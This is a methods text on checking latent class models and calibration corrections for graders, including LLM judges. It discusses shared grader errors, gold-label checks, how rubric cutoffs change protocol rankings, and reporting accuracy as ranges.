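Researchers who fit a latent class model to a panel of graders usually test its assumptions by checking whether it reproduces the observed pattern of agreement. Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016), in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, simulated data based on three medical examples in which diagnostic tests shared errors. At the sample sizes typical of such studies, goodness-of-fit tests lacked the power to detect violations large enough to matter. When some combinations of results were rare, the standard goodness-of-fit tests were also unreliable, and comparing the data with many datasets simulated from the fitted model worked better.

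*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) extended this to 504 situations with four tests, in which tests 1 and 2 shared errors on ill patients. The usual checks missed the shared errors in 26% to 36% of datasets overall, and in 41% to 58% of those with 500 patients. They flagged the correct pair 10% to 12% of the time, and the unrelated tests 3 and 4 between 50% and 65% of the time.

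One of their examples shows why. All four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and shared errors raise the agreement between tests 1 and 2 from 82% to 87%. The fitted model overestimates the accuracy of those two tests and predicts that they agree 86% of the time. It then predicts 79% agreement between tests 3 and 4, which really agree 82% of the time, so the larger misfit is between the two tests that don't share errors. In an oversight experiment, tests 1 and 2 might be two versions of one language model, and tests 3 and 4 two human experts. The check would wrongly suggest that the experts shared errors.

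### Running error-free labels through the same formula

A more direct test is to replace one grader's verdicts on a sample of answers with gold labels, which are known to be right, and repeat the calculation. The method should find almost no errors in the gold labels.

Suppose that half the answers are correct and that two graders are each right 80% of the time, but both are wrong on 12% of answers instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. With error-free gold labels as the third rater, the covariance is 0.15 between the gold labels and each grader, and 0.17 between the two graders. The three-rater formula then gives the gold labels a *J* of 0.73, or 86% accuracy, and gives each grader 91% accuracy. If a method rates error-free labels below the graders they are meant to check, it is measuring the graders' shared errors. Zhu's check of internal consistency worked the same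 way.

To test a calibration-based correction in a similar way, the experimenter estimates the grader's error rates on part of the labelled answers, corrects its score on the rest, and compares the corrected score with the experts' labels there. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* did this with 100 random splits for each of six chatbots, and its 95% intervals contained the human result 95% to 99% of the time. To compare protocols, the experimenter should estimate the error rates on one protocol's answers and test them on the other's, because a random split mixes the two and hides any difference in error rates between them.

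### Changing the rules

Some choices have no error rate, because they define what counts as correct. These include whether the matcher accepts a coarser answer, where the cut falls on a quality scale, and how the rubric is weighted. The experimenter can repeat the analysis under each defensible definition and report whether the protocols rank in the same order. Experts have to relabel the calibration set whenever the definition changes, since sensitivity under a strict rule is a poor guide to sensitivity under a loose one.

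The choice of cut can change which protocol scores higher, even with perfect measurement. Suppose answer quality is normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under protocol A, and mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5 under protocol B. With a cut at 0, 50% of A's answers and 66% of B's are good enough. With a cut at 1, the figures are 16% and 5%. Protocol B produces fewer bad answers and fewer excellent ones, and the experimenter should report both facts instead of a single accuracy.

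The same approach works for assumptions about the grader. In the comparison of protocols A and B, the raw scores favour A. If the matcher's sensitivity is 0.90 for A, the conclusion that A is better fails once the sensitivity for B is below about 0.855, a gap of 4.5 points. With 100 correct calibration answers from each protocol, the margin of error on the gap is about nine points, which is too wide to rule out a 4.5-point gap. Reducing the margin to 4.5 points would take about 400 correct answers from each protocol.

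### Reporting a range

When the data can't determine a value, the experimenter can report the full range of values consistent with the data. If we know only that the matcher's sensitivity is between 0.80 and 0.90 for each protocol, the raw scores imply an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.79 for A and 0.66 to 0.75 for B, before accounting for sampling error. The ranges overlap, so the experiment hasn't shown which protocol is better.

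Ranges also help when the calibration set lacks some kinds of answer. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the calibration set covers 80% of an agent's work, and correct results within that part make up 44.5% of the total. The other 20% could be all wrong or all right, so the accuracy lies between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true figure was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short records to the long ones gave 43.1%, which is below the possible range.

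The researchers recommend ranking one system above another only when their ranges don't overlap. In 1,000 simulations with slightly displaced ranges, this rule never contradicted the true ranks, while ranking by the middle of each range was compatible with the true ranks only 3.7% of the time. When overlapping ranges leave systems unranked, an experimenter who needs a winner has to collect more expert labels, preferably for the kinds of answer that the calibration set missed.
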